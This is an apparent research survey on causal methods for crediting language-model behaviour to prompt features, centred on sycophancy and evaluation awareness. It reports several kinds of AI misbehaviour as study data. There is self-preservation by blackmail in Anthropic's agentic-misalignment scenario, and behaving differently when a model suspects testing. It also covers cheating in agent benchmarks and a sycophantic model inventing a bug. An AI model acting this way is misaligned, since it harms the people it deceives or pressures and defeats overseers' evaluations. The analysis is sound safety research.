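# Quasi-experimental designs for attributing language model behaviour to prompt features

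## The problem of crediting a behaviour to a feature of the prompt

Researchers who study the safety of language models want to know which properties of a prompt, the text given to the model, cause which behaviours in its reply. A prompt feature is any describable property of that text, such as its format, its tone, its topic or an opinion the user states in it. Common claims are that a confident user makes the model agree, or that a question that looks like an exam makes the model behave as if someone were grading it. These are causal claims, but much of the evidence for them comes from prompts that people happened to write, in which features occur together. To separate the features, a researcher can intervene directly by changing one of them, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. The alternative is a quasi-experiment, in which the researcher draws causal conclusions from variation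 they did not randomise. Economists developed most of the quasi-experimental methods for questions on which they could not run experiments.

Much of this research concerns sycophancy and evaluation awareness. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour the user's stated view or feelings over accuracy or honest criticism. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, which says that a sycophantic model prefers answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the AI company Anthropic's report on its safety tests of a new model, gives an example. A user asks for help debugging correct code, and the model invents an error to satisfy the request.

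Suppose that in a log of conversations, a model agrees more often with users who sound sure of themselves. Their confidence may bring out sycophancy, but they may also be right more often, and a model that merely agreed with correct claims would produce the same log. One remedy is to record whether each claim is correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, which labels each user claim for validity so that a grader can tell deserved from undeserved agreement.

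Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell test prompts from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates this capability from the propensity to wonder about being tested and to act on the answer, and a model may have the capability without much of the propensity. In an example from the Sonnet 4.5 system card, an automated auditor played a user who kept voicing a strong political opinion and then reversing it at the first nuanced reply. After the third round the model answered, "I think you're testing me". Refusals or remarks of this kind appeared in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts, especially where the scenario was unusual or implausible by design. This makes the refusals hard to interpret, because a model may refuse an outlandish request either because it takes the request for a test or simply because the request is outlandish.

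### A worked example: refusals and format

Suppose a model's refusals depend only on the format of the prompt. It refuses 30% of multiple-choice prompts and 10% of free-form ones, regardless of who sends them or why. A researcher collects 1,000 prompts from tests and 1,000 from real use. Multiple-choice prompts make up 90% of the test set and 10% of the real-use set.

| Format | Test prompts | Refusals | Real-use prompts | Refusals |
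|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Free-form | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

The gap is zero within each format but 16 percentage points in the bottom row. Anyone who saw only that row would conclude that the model is warier when someone tests it.

The numbers are invented, but benchmark questions do tend to come in rigid layouts, unlike everyday requests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, set out to break this link between layout and testing. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations, yet telling the model that it was under evaluation produced no significant change.

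### Potential outcomes, confounders and overlap

Statisticians make the question exact with potential outcomes. For prompt $i$, let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome if the prompt has the feature and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome if it lacks it. Here $Y$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the feature is "being a test". The effect on one prompt is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and the average effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,].$$

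Collected data contain only one of the two outcomes for each prompt. Let $T$ be 1 for prompts that have the feature and 0 for the rest. The raw gap then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T{=}0] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T{=}1]}_{\text{effect on prompts with the feature}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T{=}1] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid T{=}0]}_{\text{difference that existed anyway}}$$

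In the example the effect is zero, because the model would have refused 28% of the test prompts even if nobody had used them as tests. The second part is therefore 28% minus 12%, which accounts for all 16 points.

Format is the confounder here, something that affects the outcome and also varies with the feature under study. The cure is to compare like with like. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, state the two conditions under which this works. Write $F$ for whatever the researcher holds fixed, in this case format:

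$$\text{Unconfoundedness: } (Y(0), Y(1)) \perp T \mid F \qquad\quad \text{Overlap: } 0 < P(T{=}1 \mid F) < 1$$

Unconfoundedness means that among prompts of the same format, knowing which ones are tests gives no further information about how they would have turned out. Overlap means that each format contains both test prompts and real-use prompts. If both hold, the average effect equals a weighted average of the gaps within formats:

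$$\tau = \sum_f P(F{=}f)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T{=}1, F{=}f] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T{=}0, F{=}f]\big) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.$$

Reweighting the prompts gives the same answer. The researcher weights each prompt by the inverse of its group's share of the prompts in that format. Tests make up a tenth of the free-form prompts, so each free-form test prompt counts ten times, while each multiple-choice test prompt counts 1/0.9 times. The weighted refusals among test prompts come to $270/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 400$ out of 2,000, or 20%, and the real-use prompts also give 20%. Reweighting also shows how an estimate becomes less reliable as overlap shrinks. If only one free-form test prompt remained against 900 free-form prompts from real use, it would have a weight of 901, and the result would depend on whether the model refused it.

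If every test prompt is multiple-choice, the free-form row contains no tests, and no adjustment can recover the average effect over all prompts, because the data don't show how the model would behave on a free-form test. As long as some real-use prompts are also multiple-choice, the researcher can still estimate the effect of being a test on prompts in that format. If all real-use prompts are free-form, the researcher can't estimate that effect either. The raw gap becomes 30% minus 10%, and a model that reacts only to tests would produce the same table as a model that reacts only to format, however much data of this kind the researcher collects.

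### Natural and isolated effects

One could object that the 16 points are a real effect of the prompt being a test. Test authors choose multiple-choice layouts because they are easy to grade, so being a test causes the prompt's format, and the format causes the refusal. Format is then a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect, and adjusting for it removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. The table cannot show which reading is right, because the two readings concern different quantities.

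Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *TEXT-TRANSPORT*, defined the first of these quantities for human readers, and the definition carries over if a model takes the reader's place. Split a text $X$ into the attribute of interest, $a(X)$, and everything else, $a^c(X)$. The natural effect compares texts that have the attribute with texts that lack it, and lets the rest of the text follow its usual distribution in each group:

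$$\tau_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P(a^c \mid a=1)}[Y(1, a^c)] - \mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P(a^c \mid a=0)}[Y(0, a^c)]$$

The natural effect of a feature is the combined effect of the feature and whatever usually accompanies it in real text. When nothing outside the text affects the outcome, the natural effect equals the raw gap, which is 16 points in the example.

In Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, the rest of the text follows one and the same distribution, $P^*$, on both sides of the comparison:

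$$\tau_{\text{iso}} = \mathbb{E}_{a^c \sim P^*}[\,Y(1, a^c) - Y(0, a^c)\,]$$

In the example, this isolated effect is zero for any $P^*$, but in general it depends on $P^*$. If being a test instead added 10 points to refusals on multiple-choice prompts and nothing on free-form ones, the isolated effect would be 9 points with the mix of formats found in tests, 1 point with the mix found in real use, and 5 points with the pooled collection. All three are correct, so readers cannot use a reported effect unless the study names the distribution it used.

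The 2023 paper prefers the natural effect, arguing that optimism, for instance, nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone is hard to interpret. The 2025 paper considers machine-written texts that contain both factual errors and inflammatory language. Someone deciding whether to correct the errors, the tone or both needs to know the isolated effect of each. For prompts, the natural effect suits a forecast, such as how often a model will refuse a planned set of test prompts, and the isolated effect suits an explanation, including any claim that the model refuses because it recognises a test.

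### How a model differs from a human subject

Social scientists cannot observe both potential outcomes for the same person under the same conditions. A patient who took a drug cannot also have gone without it, and a person who has already answered a question may answer it differently the second time. But if a language model's weights, the numbers set in training, no longer change, a researcher can run it on a prompt, alter the prompt and run it again from the same starting state, with no memory of the first run. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes researchers classifying each prompt as polite or not, generating the opposite version, sending both to the same GPT-4-Turbo model at the same time and comparing the lengths of the replies. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) uses the ability to rerun a model to simulate data with both potential outcomes,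 for testing methods that are normally applied to data with only one.

The outcome of a single run is still partly chance, because models usually sample their words at random. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) represents this by assigning to each prompt $p$, with the weights frozen, a probability distribution $K(p, \cdot)$ over possible outputs. A researcher then compares the probability of refusal under one prompt with the probability under another. Estimating each probability takes repeated runs. If the true rate is $r$, the standard error after $n$ runs is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. For a rate of 30%, this is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 runs and falls to one point only after 2,100. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, recommend repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt as one check, because an edit that matters should change the output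 by more than this noise. They also stress that an edit to a text usually changes more than its target, which makes it a compound treatment.

The distribution $K(p, \cdot)$ depends only on the prompt, which matters for evaluation awareness. If a test author and a customer send the same text to the same model, the chance of a refusal is the same for both. The purpose behind a prompt can therefore affect the reply only through something in the input, such as its layout, an implausible detail or an explicit announcement that it is a test. "The model behaves differently in tests" is at best shorthand for a claim that cues of this kind change the model's behaviour, and the causal question is which cues do so.

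All this assumes that the researcher has the whole input, but logs of real conversations often lack part of it. The operator of a service may place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before each user's message. The service may also add memory, which consists of notes about the user from earlier conversations. It may have changed the model version between days, or it may use a router, a component that sends some requests to one model and some to another. Any of these can confound a comparison if it varies with the feature under study. For example, people who have told an assistant they want encouragement may also write more warmly. If the stored note about that preference causes the assistant to praise them, a researcher who sees only the warm messages would wrongly attribute the praise to their warmth.

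Model versions can differ greatly in how they respond to the same prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added an opening line to a prompt that tempted the model to cheat. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative, but if it is roughly right, a log that mixed the two versions without labelling them would give an average rate that described neither. If the newer version had also received more of the prompts that mention a benchmark, part of its lower rate of cheating would be mistaken for an effect of the line.

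Li and colleagues measured one such hidden cause. In their benchmark, a judge model assesses whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. Each of six models judged real-use transcripts written by itself and the other five, with about 50 samples for every pairing of judge and writer. The identity of the writing model explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. In an unconfounded collection, it would have explained none. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Li and colleagues also had the judge model rewrite up to nine of the last messages in each transcript, but the original writer's identity still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variance. Researchers who compare test transcripts from one model with real-use transcripts from another could therefore mistake the second model's style for a sign of real use.

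It would seem that a complete log solves the problem. If the researcher has the full input and knows the model version and its settings, nothing else can influence the output except chance, so adjusting for the entire text leaves no room for an unmeasured confounder. But it leaves no room for a comparison either. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, put the difficulty with the example of polite and rude emails and the time people take to answer them. Politeness is a property of the text. Once the text is fixed, so is the politeness, and the probability that the email is polite is either 0 or 1:

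$$P(T{=}1 \mid X{=}x) \in \{0, 1\} \quad \text{for every text } x.$$

A polite email and a rude one never have exactly the same words, so adjustment has to use a coarser description of the text that keeps the confounders but leaves out the feature. Format was such a description in the worked example. Researchers often use an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text, but Feldman and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive embedding predicts the feature perfectly and so destroys overlap, while a weaker one omits some of the confounders. Lin and colleagues (2025) are less concerned about overlap, since any representation of the rest of the text is incomplete and so cannot fully determine the feature. That is fair, but the missing information may include a confounder, and they also warn that rich embeddings push some probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the weights become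 extreme. Several estimators try to keep the confounding part of the text and discard the part that only predicts the feature.

### Four designs for prompts that nobody randomised

Researchers cannot always rerun the model. The company may have retired the version, the system prompt and memory may be private, or the outcome may be something the user does, such as returning the next day. Researchers must then use existing data. Each design below relies on an identifying assumption, a condition that must hold for a comparison in the data to equal a causal effect.

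*Adjustment or matching* compares prompts that have the feature with prompts that lack it but are alike in every other recorded respect, as the comparison within formats did. Its identifying assumption is that no unrecorded confounder remains among these prompts. It also needs overlap, meaning that similar prompts must occur both with and without the feature.

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that experienced some event with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Suppose a company rewrites the system prompt for its website but not for its phone app. Refusals fall from 12% to 7% on the website and from 12% to 10% in the app, so the estimated effect of the rewrite is a drop of 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. The identifying assumption, called parallel trends, is that refusals on the website would also have fallen by 2 points without the rewrite.

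*Regression discontinuity* applies where a rule switches the feature on at a cutoff. If a service inserts a reminder of its policies once a conversation passes 50 messages, researchers can compare conversations just under that length with those just over it. The comparison is valid only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes abruptly at the cutoff, so it would fail if, say, the service also switched models at message 50. The estimate holds for conversations of about that length and may not extend to short ones.

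*Instrumental variables* designs use an outside factor, the instrument, that shifts how often the feature occurs. In the earlier example, the model refuses 30% of multiple-choice prompts and 10% of free-form ones. Suppose an app update offers users a multiple-choice template and reaches some phones a week before others. On the early phones, the share of multiple-choice prompts rises from 10% to 30%, and refusals rise from 12% to 16%. Dividing the second change by the first gives $4/20$, so the estimated effect of format is 20 points, which is the true value. The identifying assumption is that the update is connected to refusals only through prompt format, so it must not have reached a different sort of user first or changed the system prompt at the same time. Even then, the estimate covers only the prompts whose format the template changed, provided that the template pushed nobody towards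 free-form writing.

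## Evaluation awareness and the format of benchmark questions

The best-known evidence that models can tell tests from real use comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, including public benchmarks and real interactions, and asked models which came from tests. The usual score for this task is the AUC (or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. According to Devbunova's summary, the best models reached about 0.83 and humans about 0.92.

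A high AUC shows that the model can detect some difference between the test transcripts and the real ones, but not which of the many differences it uses. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, list several that Needham's team identified, including testing vocabulary, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges. The task is harder on the corpus's 500 plain chat conversations. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, give AUCs of 0.819 for humans and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these, and the best of the 37 open-weight models they ran themselves reached 0.714.

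### Probes as evidence

Asking a model whether a prompt is a test may itself suggest that it is one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a text. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether it knew it was being evaluated, and supplied the answer "yes" in one copy of the prompt and "no" in another. The average difference in activations between such copies gives a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

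This probe separated test items from real requests in a standard dataset with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful about evaluation. In three of four sets of deception tests, it also classified more than 80% of the prompts as test-like.

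The baselines show that length and special characters are not the whole explanation, but they don't rule out layout. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, points out that the test half of that standard dataset consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the other half consists of real user requests. The probe misclassified some real requests about lists of numbers, which resemble benchmark problems in mathematics, and this is consistent with an effect of layout.

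### Crossing format with context

In the data used for most probes, tests have a benchmark layout and real queries are free-form, so the formats of the two groups barely overlap. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, free-form tests and real queries with a benchmark layout. The table gives the share of prompts that each of two probes classified as tests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

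| Layout | Purpose | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form | Real use | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark | Real use | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Free-form | Test | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |

MMLU is a benchmark of general knowledge, ARC of school science and GSM8K of school mathematics. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. MuTual is a test of reasoning about dialogues, and Devbunova took only the opening line of each dialogue.

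The standard probe was trained on only the top two rows. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT queries only 113, so a probe could have distinguished them by length. Devbunova therefore matched the two groups on this one confounder, dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drawing a matching number of ShareGPT queries for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The matching did not cover the other two cells, where the rewritten queries were slightly longer and the MuTual lines were shorter.

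For the third row, DeepSeek-V3 selected the ShareGPT queries that would suit one of the three benchmarks and rewrote them in that benchmark's style, typically as a question with four options and no marked answer. Among ShareGPT queries, the new layout raised the share classified as tests from 0% to 94.5%. Among prompts in benchmark style, the share was only 4.3 points higher for real tests than for rewritten queries. The selection of suitable queries can't explain the increase from 0%, because the standard probe classified practically none of the free-form ShareGPT queries as tests, suitable or not.

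Machine rewriting alone cannot explain the result either. Devbunova also had DeepSeek rewrite the queries in formal academic prose without a benchmark layout, and the probe still classified about 0% of them as tests. This second rewrite serves as a paraphrase baseline, which measures how much the output changes when rewording preserves the meaning.

Some of the early benchmark-style rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek had supplied, for instance in a filled-in "Answer:" field. Removing these answers raised the share of rewrites classified as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers were not what made the rewrites look like tests. Benchmark questions normally stop before the answer, and this probe reads the activations at the very end of the prompt, so a completed answer probably made the ending less like that of a benchmark question and hid part of the effect of format.

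### What the improved probe may have learned

Devbunova trained the second probe on 80% of the prompts from all four cells and tested it on the rest. It classified all of the MuTual lines as tests, but only 7.2% of the rewritten queries. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label.

The design does not support that conclusion, because both real-use cells come from ShareGPT and neither test cell does. Source therefore predicts the label perfectly, so overlap fails for source as it did for format. A probe that had only learned to recognise material from ShareGPT would produce the same column of results, and the held-out 20% cannot rule this out because it comes from the same sources.

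The perfect score on MuTual adds to the suspicion. The opening line of a dialogue, without the test question about it, contains little to show that it comes from a test, and the model can infer a prompt's purpose only from the input. A probe that identifies every such line has therefore more likely learned what MuTual lines look like, perhaps that they are short. For the same reason, the standard probe's 0% on these lines is weak evidence of a failure to recognise tests.

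Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks made up of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. This would be expected if the second probe had learned what four particular test sources look like, but it may also be that bare harmful requests contain few signs of a test.

A free-form test built from ShareGPT queries would settle whether the probe tracks a query's source or its context. A researcher could take queries that the probe has not seen and add a casual sentence to some of them showing that the user will grade the answer. The rest would get an equally long sentence about something else. A probe that tracks source would classify all the queries as real use, while one that tracks context would classify those with the grading sentence as tests.

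Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to models and asked whether each was a test or real use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.644 on the chat conversations to 0.491 on these prompts, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both models correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark questions as tests but almost none of the rewritten queries as real use. If the four cells are equally large, a rule based only on layout would score 0.5, so these models behaved much as such a rule would. The best of 32 runs reached 0.622. These results are good evidence that format has an effect, but the MuTual lines make it hard to conclude from the low scores that models have no other way of recognising tests.

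### Later probes

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, controlled for format when they built their probe. They used 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same task, framed once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the activation at the end of prompt $x$, the direction $v$ and the score $s$ are

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\big(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\big), \qquad s(x) = a(x)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

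The subtraction should largely cancel whatever the two prompts in a pair share, including their layout. But Heidari and colleagues then tested how well the probe separated real queries in WildChat, a log of chatbot conversations, from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. They acknowledge that WildChat and MASK differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make these features unlikely to dominate the direction.

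This only partly answers the objection, because the direction may still separate WildChat from MASK by style. The word "evaluator" and exam-like prose often occur together in training text, so both may shift the activations in the same direction. Random directions did worse, but that comparison cannot distinguish a direction for style from a direction for evaluation.

Noël's experiment gives this concern some support. Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then tested every pairing with the same task text. If the directions computed from these pairs all captured the same sense of being tested, they should be nearly identical. Directions from the same pair on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. Across four sizes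 of the Qwen2.5 model, changing only the ordinary-use framing changed the correlation between probe score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël also built a direction with no information about evaluation, and it still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores because surface form alone largely separates the two classes in the standard dataset.

Researchers therefore need to control format both in the prompts used to build a probe and in those used to score it. Nayan and colleagues came close to doing this when they built probes from contrasting pairs and scored them on Devbunova's four cells. Across ten Gemma models, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer. Choosing the best of up to 47 layers on the same data inflates these scores, and the averages across layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. Source also remains a confounder.

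### Rewriting prompts until a probe rates them as real

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, started with 371 role-play prompts in which the model plays a character who often has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each prompt seven times to make it more natural, and the researchers kept the version, original included, that the probe from Nguyen and colleagues rated most like real use. On average across six models, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Xiong and colleagues attribute the change to evaluation awareness.

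The procedure is circular as evidence that the new prompts are more realistic, because the researchers selected rewrites for a high probe score. The mean score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, but if the seven versions' scores varied randomly around the original's with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest would beat the original by $1.35\sigma$ on average. The researchers also tested random changes to the sentences as a control. These left the share of prompts above the probe's threshold at about 15%, against 26% for the selected rewrites, but the control does not remove the problem because the researchers did not pick the highest-scoring of seven random changes. The instructions to Claude also drew on the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that the probe classifies shorter prompts with less formatting as real use.

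Separate models judged the answers, so the change in them is not circular, but the rewrite is a compound treatment. In one original, the model plays an employee who has missed a deadline and must reply to the manager. In the rewrite, a user who has missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager. Claude 4.1 Opus made an excuse in the first case and advised honesty in the second. A model that could not recognise tests might do the same, since playing a liar and advising a worried person are different tasks. The instructions for the rewrites called for this switch from role-play to advice throughout.

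A better comparison would use the highest- and lowest-scoring of the seven rewrites of the same prompt. Both would ask for advice, so a difference in honesty between them would be better evidence of what the probe measures, though the two could still differ in length or detail.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use the tested model in place of the probe. In their audits, one model plays the user and simulates the environment of another, the target. A copy of the target criticises each proposed move and picks the version that looks most like real use. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, the share of comparisons in which it ranked the audit as more realistic than a real transcript rose from 10% to 26%. The same model selects and judges, but this is less of a problem here because the aim is an audit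 that this model can't tell from real use. For one baseline, which picks the most realistic branch of a longer audit, they also used separate real transcripts for selection and scoring. The rewriting pulled audits away from their assigned purpose, but the gain in realism persisted among those that stayed close to it.

### Asking models which cues they noticed

A simpler approach is to ask the model why it thinks a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) uses a taxonomy from Needham's team to sort the answers of six small models into four kinds of cue: rigid formatting, artificial details such as mock websites, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial details made up more than 90% of the stated reasons. In models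 with around 12 billion, their share fell to about 60%, while memory and reasoning about purpose rose to about 35%.

This is consistent with Devbunova's claim that format matters, and it points to cues that the two-by-two design did not vary. But a stated reason may not be the real cause, as Singh and Chaudhary themselves warn, and the wording of the question can shape the reply. Questions that mention evaluation may lead a model to look for keywords, so Li and colleagues made three of their benchmark's 20 questions indirect, asking, for example, whether a conversation seems to have arisen naturally.

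The reported cues are therefore most useful as a list of things to edit. Singh and Chaudhary tested a related list, which they drew from a method that estimates how much each word contributes to the verdict. They had a model replace the words that pointed towards a test, which changed the verdict from "evaluation" to "deployment" on 48% of 200 prompts, averaged over the six models. They compared these edits with changes to the models' activations, but not with a neutral rewording. That baseline matters because Nayan and colleagues found that a neutral paraphrase alone significantly reduced 13 of 36 models' accuracy at telling tests from real use.

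## Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so they have studied the effect of recognition on behaviour indirectly. They have sorted runs by what the model writes about its situation, told the model it is being tested, edited its reasoning or its weights, and replayed a real incident with some details changed.

### Sorting runs by what the model says

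The best-known comparison comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that an executive was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. In one version they added a notice that the model was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, with an instruction to deliberate over which before going on. They ran this version 500 times, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

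| Model's stated conclusion | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 107 (21.4%) | 59 (55.1%) |
| Evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 21 (6.5%) |
| None | 69 (13.8%) | – |

The gap is almost 49 percentage points. Anthropic suggests that artificial scenarios may therefore understate how often models would misbehave in real use, but warns that a model's stated reasoning may not match the process that produced its output. Even if every statement were sincere, the model's conclusion about whether it was being tested might not have caused the gap.

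All 500 runs started from the same prompt and differ only in the words the model sampled, so no prompt feature can confound the comparison. But words sampled early in a run can influence both the model's conclusion about whether the scenario is real and its decision to blackmail. A model that starts by dwelling on the threat of replacement may be more likely to treat the scenario as real and also more likely to resort to blackmail. In the invented example below, the stated conclusion has no effect on blackmail.

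| Opening of the reasoning | Says "real" | Of these, blackmail | Says "evaluation" | Of these, blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwells on the threat | 180 | 108 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Does not | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| All | 220 | 110 (50%) | 780 | 50 (6.4%) |

The bottom row looks much like Anthropic's result, although the two rates are identical within each of the rows above it. Let $B$ stand for blackmail and $S$ for the stated conclusion, and let $do(S{=}s)$ mean that a researcher sets the conclusion instead of leaving it to the model. Sorting the runs estimates the left-hand side of

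$$P(B \mid S{=}\text{real}) - P(B \mid S{=}\text{test}) \;\neq\; P(B \mid do(S{=}\text{real})) - P(B \mid do(S{=}\text{test})),$$

and the two sides are equal only if nothing earlier in the run affects both the conclusion and the action. That is hard to believe of a model that writes each word in light of all the words before it. A model already inclined towards blackmail may also settle on whichever conclusion fits.

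The same experiment does contain a sound comparison, because the researchers decided which runs received the notice. Without the notice, Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of 100 runs when its goal conflicted with the company's and in 86% when it faced only replacement. With the notice, the overall rate was between 16% and 30%, depending on what happened in the 69 runs without a conclusion. The notice therefore reduced blackmail by at least 56 percentage points. However, the notice is a compound treatment, because it both mentions evaluations and makes the model stop and think about its situation.

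Anthropic observes that the high default rates return only when the model calls the scenario real, and takes this as a hint that models normally assume they are in a real setting. But the blackmail rate in those runs was 55%, well below the default rate of 86%. If the model assumes by default that the scenario is real, something other than concluding that it is real must explain why the model blackmailed less often in these runs.

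### Labels and notices

Researchers can avoid sorting on the model's own output by comparing prompts on something fixed before the run. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a single-author draft, examines two such features. The first is whether a prompt in Needham's corpus is labelled as a test or as real use. The second is whether the system prompt includes a notice announcing an evaluation and saying that safety researchers will review the reply and that it will be compared with deployment behaviour. Six models answered 100 prompts with each label, once with the notice and once with a plain system prompt. Their average refusal rates were as follows.

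| Label | Plain system prompt | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| Real use | 4.7% | 5.7% |

Every model refused test prompts more often. The difference ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi K2 to 13.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, and it remained significant for five of the six models after correction for multiple comparisons. The notice did not change any model's overall refusal rate by more than 1.5 points.

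The gap between the labels is a natural effect. About half of the test prompts came from alignment tests, which often contain requests that a model should refuse. The test prompts also differ from everyday requests in format, the confounder that Devbunova studied. Jonnalagadda therefore describes the label as a predictor of refusal, not a cause.

If recognising a test caused the eleven-point gap, telling the model in real-use prompts that it is being tested should close part of it. This notice closed about one point. That is some evidence against recognition as the cause, but the test is weak because a model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, even if it recognises a test.

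A fairer test uses prompts that models might plausibly refuse. When Jonnalagadda used only alignment-test prompts, the notice lowered Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 percentage points and raised Qwen3-235B's by 5.4. The other four models showed no detectable change, partly because they answered only 100 prompts each, while Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-235B answered 297 each. DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate rose by 5.0 points, nearly as much as Qwen3-235B's, but with a 95% interval from −1 to +12.

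Opus 4.7's fall is harder to dismiss, but recognising a test may not be the cause. The notice's mention of deployment behaviour may work as an instruction to answer as usual. Jonnalagadda tested each of the notice's three claims separately and detected no effect from any of them. For Opus 4.7, the three estimates add up to −7.7 points, close to the −6.7 points for the full notice, so each claim may contribute a little, but the data are too noisy to show how much.

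Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, found a much more uniform response. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation, scored by a red team, raised refusals in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 13.8 points, compared with 3.9 points for harmless requests. A note saying that the service logged replies for product improvement raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points, so neither the extra text nor the mention of monitoring explains most of the 13.8-point rise.

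A further note said that an AI safety team would review the logs for compliance with usage policies, and it raised refusals by 4.6 points more than the product-improvement note did. Garg and colleagues attribute this difference to the suggestion of an evaluation. But the note also mentions usage policies, and a reminder of the rules could make a model more careful even if it did not recognise a test. A note that mentioned the policies but not a review would separate the two explanations.

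Differences in wording may also explain why studies of notices disagree. The studies examined different behaviour, too. Hsu and Arnesen, who found no significant effect, studied agents working on tasks, while Garg's team counted refusals of plainly harmful requests.

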